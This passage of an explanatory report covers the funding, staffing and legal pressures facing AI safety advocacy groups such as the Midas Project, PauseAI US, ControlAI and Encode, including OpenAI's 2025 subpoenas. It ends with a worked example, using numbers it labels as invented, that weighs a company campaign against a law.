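The tax advantage doesn't help much if foundations won't fund campaigns against AI companies. When Johnston launched The Midas Project, he said such campaigns were controversial and risky, so some foundations avoided them for reputational and strategic reasons. He asked individuals to give instead. The group also refuses donations from the companies it monitors and their leaders, and may turn down any gift that would compromise its independence.

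Groups that ask governments for something drastic have trouble raising money too. PauseAI US received nothing in the 2024 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity, although the fund had given it smaller grants before. The decision surprised Holly Elmore, the group's director. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer post, that the group had money only until the end of that year.

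ControlAI asks individuals who can give $100,000 or more to get in touch. Its leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of winning a ban with $50 million a year, and 30 percent with $500 million. On those figures, each percentage point after the first 10 costs, on average, more than four times as much as the earlier ones. But the leaders admit that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. In the comments under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader agreed that it was odd to put such a precise number in the title of a request for money. Another wanted evidence that ControlAI's earlier forecasts had been accurate.

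AI developers are the richest potential donors, and their money will tend to go to lobbying for legislation, probably legislation they find acceptable. A company that wants its rivals to accept the same restraint can gain from funding efforts to pass a law, as Anthropic might from its gift to Public First Action, but it gains nothing from funding a campaign against itself.

### People who move between groups and companies

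The field is small enough that the same people often work with more than one group. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024, then joined Encode, where he worked on SB 53. Johnston was a board member of PauseAI when he launched the Midas Project. These overlaps spread experience, but they also mean that groups that look independent may share the same opinions.

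Former company employees also take part in this work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Steven Adler, who testified at the Canadian hearings that ControlAI helped bring about, both used to work at OpenAI. They know things outsiders can't find out. But an advocate who hopes to work at a developer later has a reason not to antagonise it, and a group that needs access to a company's models has an even stronger one. Miotti and colleagues complain that many company researchers worry about extinction privately but say nothing in public.

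### Retaliation

When a reader asked in 2024 why the Midas Project's website didn't name its staff, Johnston said the work could make powerful enemies. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode.

Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025, while he and his wife were having dinner, to serve a subpoena. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, university students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was then weeks away from its final votes on SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked his group for a list of everyone it had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

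OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics because several had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably look for evidence that its opponent is coordinating a campaign, but messages about a state safety bill are much harder to connect to that dispute. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and said OpenAI never replied to his formal objection to handing over his messages.

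A group needs lawyers to answer a subpoena, even if the company later drops it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's legal bill for 2024 was almost twice PauseAI US's entire spending, so a demand that one group could absorb might stop another's work for months. Johnston said that insurers had become unwilling to cover the Midas Project. OpenAI subpoenaed both a group that mostly campaigns against companies and one that mostly lobbies, so focusing on lobbying did not protect a group from subpoenas.

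### An example with invented numbers

A funder who can pay for only one campaign has to weigh each one's chance of winning against how much of the industry a win would cover and how long it would last. Suppose a company campaign and a legislative campaign cost the same, and a win in either produces the same safeguard at every developer it covers. The numbers below are invented.

| | Company campaign | Law |
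|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the frontier covered | 20% | 90% |
| Delay before it takes effect | None | Two years |
| Chance of surviving each further year | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The value of each option is its chance of success, times its coverage, times the number of years we can expect it to be in force. Over five years the company's promise is in force for the whole first year, for the second with probability 0.7, for the third with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and so on. The law covers only the last three years:

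company: 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24) = 0.22

law: 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.24

A value of 1 would mean that the safeguard covered the whole frontier for one year, so both options are worth a little under three months of full coverage. The answer changes with the length of time:

| Years counted | Company campaign | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Five | 0.22 | 0.24 |
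| Ten | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The company campaign is worth twice as much as the law if AI becomes dangerous in three years, and half as much if that takes ten. The two are worth about the same if it takes between four and five years. Two funders who agree on everything else can therefore reasonably choose opposite routes if they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous.

A funder who is unsure whether to plan for three years or ten can average the results. If the two periods are equally likely, the law scores 0.30 and the company campaign 0.22. The funder would have to be about 75 percent confident in the shorter period to prefer the company campaign, because the law's lead over ten years is larger than the company campaign's lead over three.

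Modest changes to the inputs can matter as much as the time left. Over ten years, the two options would be about equal if the law had a 5 percent chance of passing, if rivals copied the company's promise until it covered 40 percent of the frontier, or if the promise lasted as well as the law. Over three years, they would be nearly equal if the law took effect after one year, the time SB 53 took from its introduction to its first duties. The example also ignores how each route affects the other, and a promise that weakened support for a bill would be worth less than these figures suggest.

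Adding up the years also assumes that protection is equally valuable in each one. Someone who expects the danger in a particular year should count only that year. The company campaign is worth 0.06 in the second year and 0.04 in the third, while the law is worth nothing in the second year and 0.09 in the third. On these numbers, a funder who expects a catastrophe in the third year should fund lobbying for the law, even though the company campaign does better over all three years.
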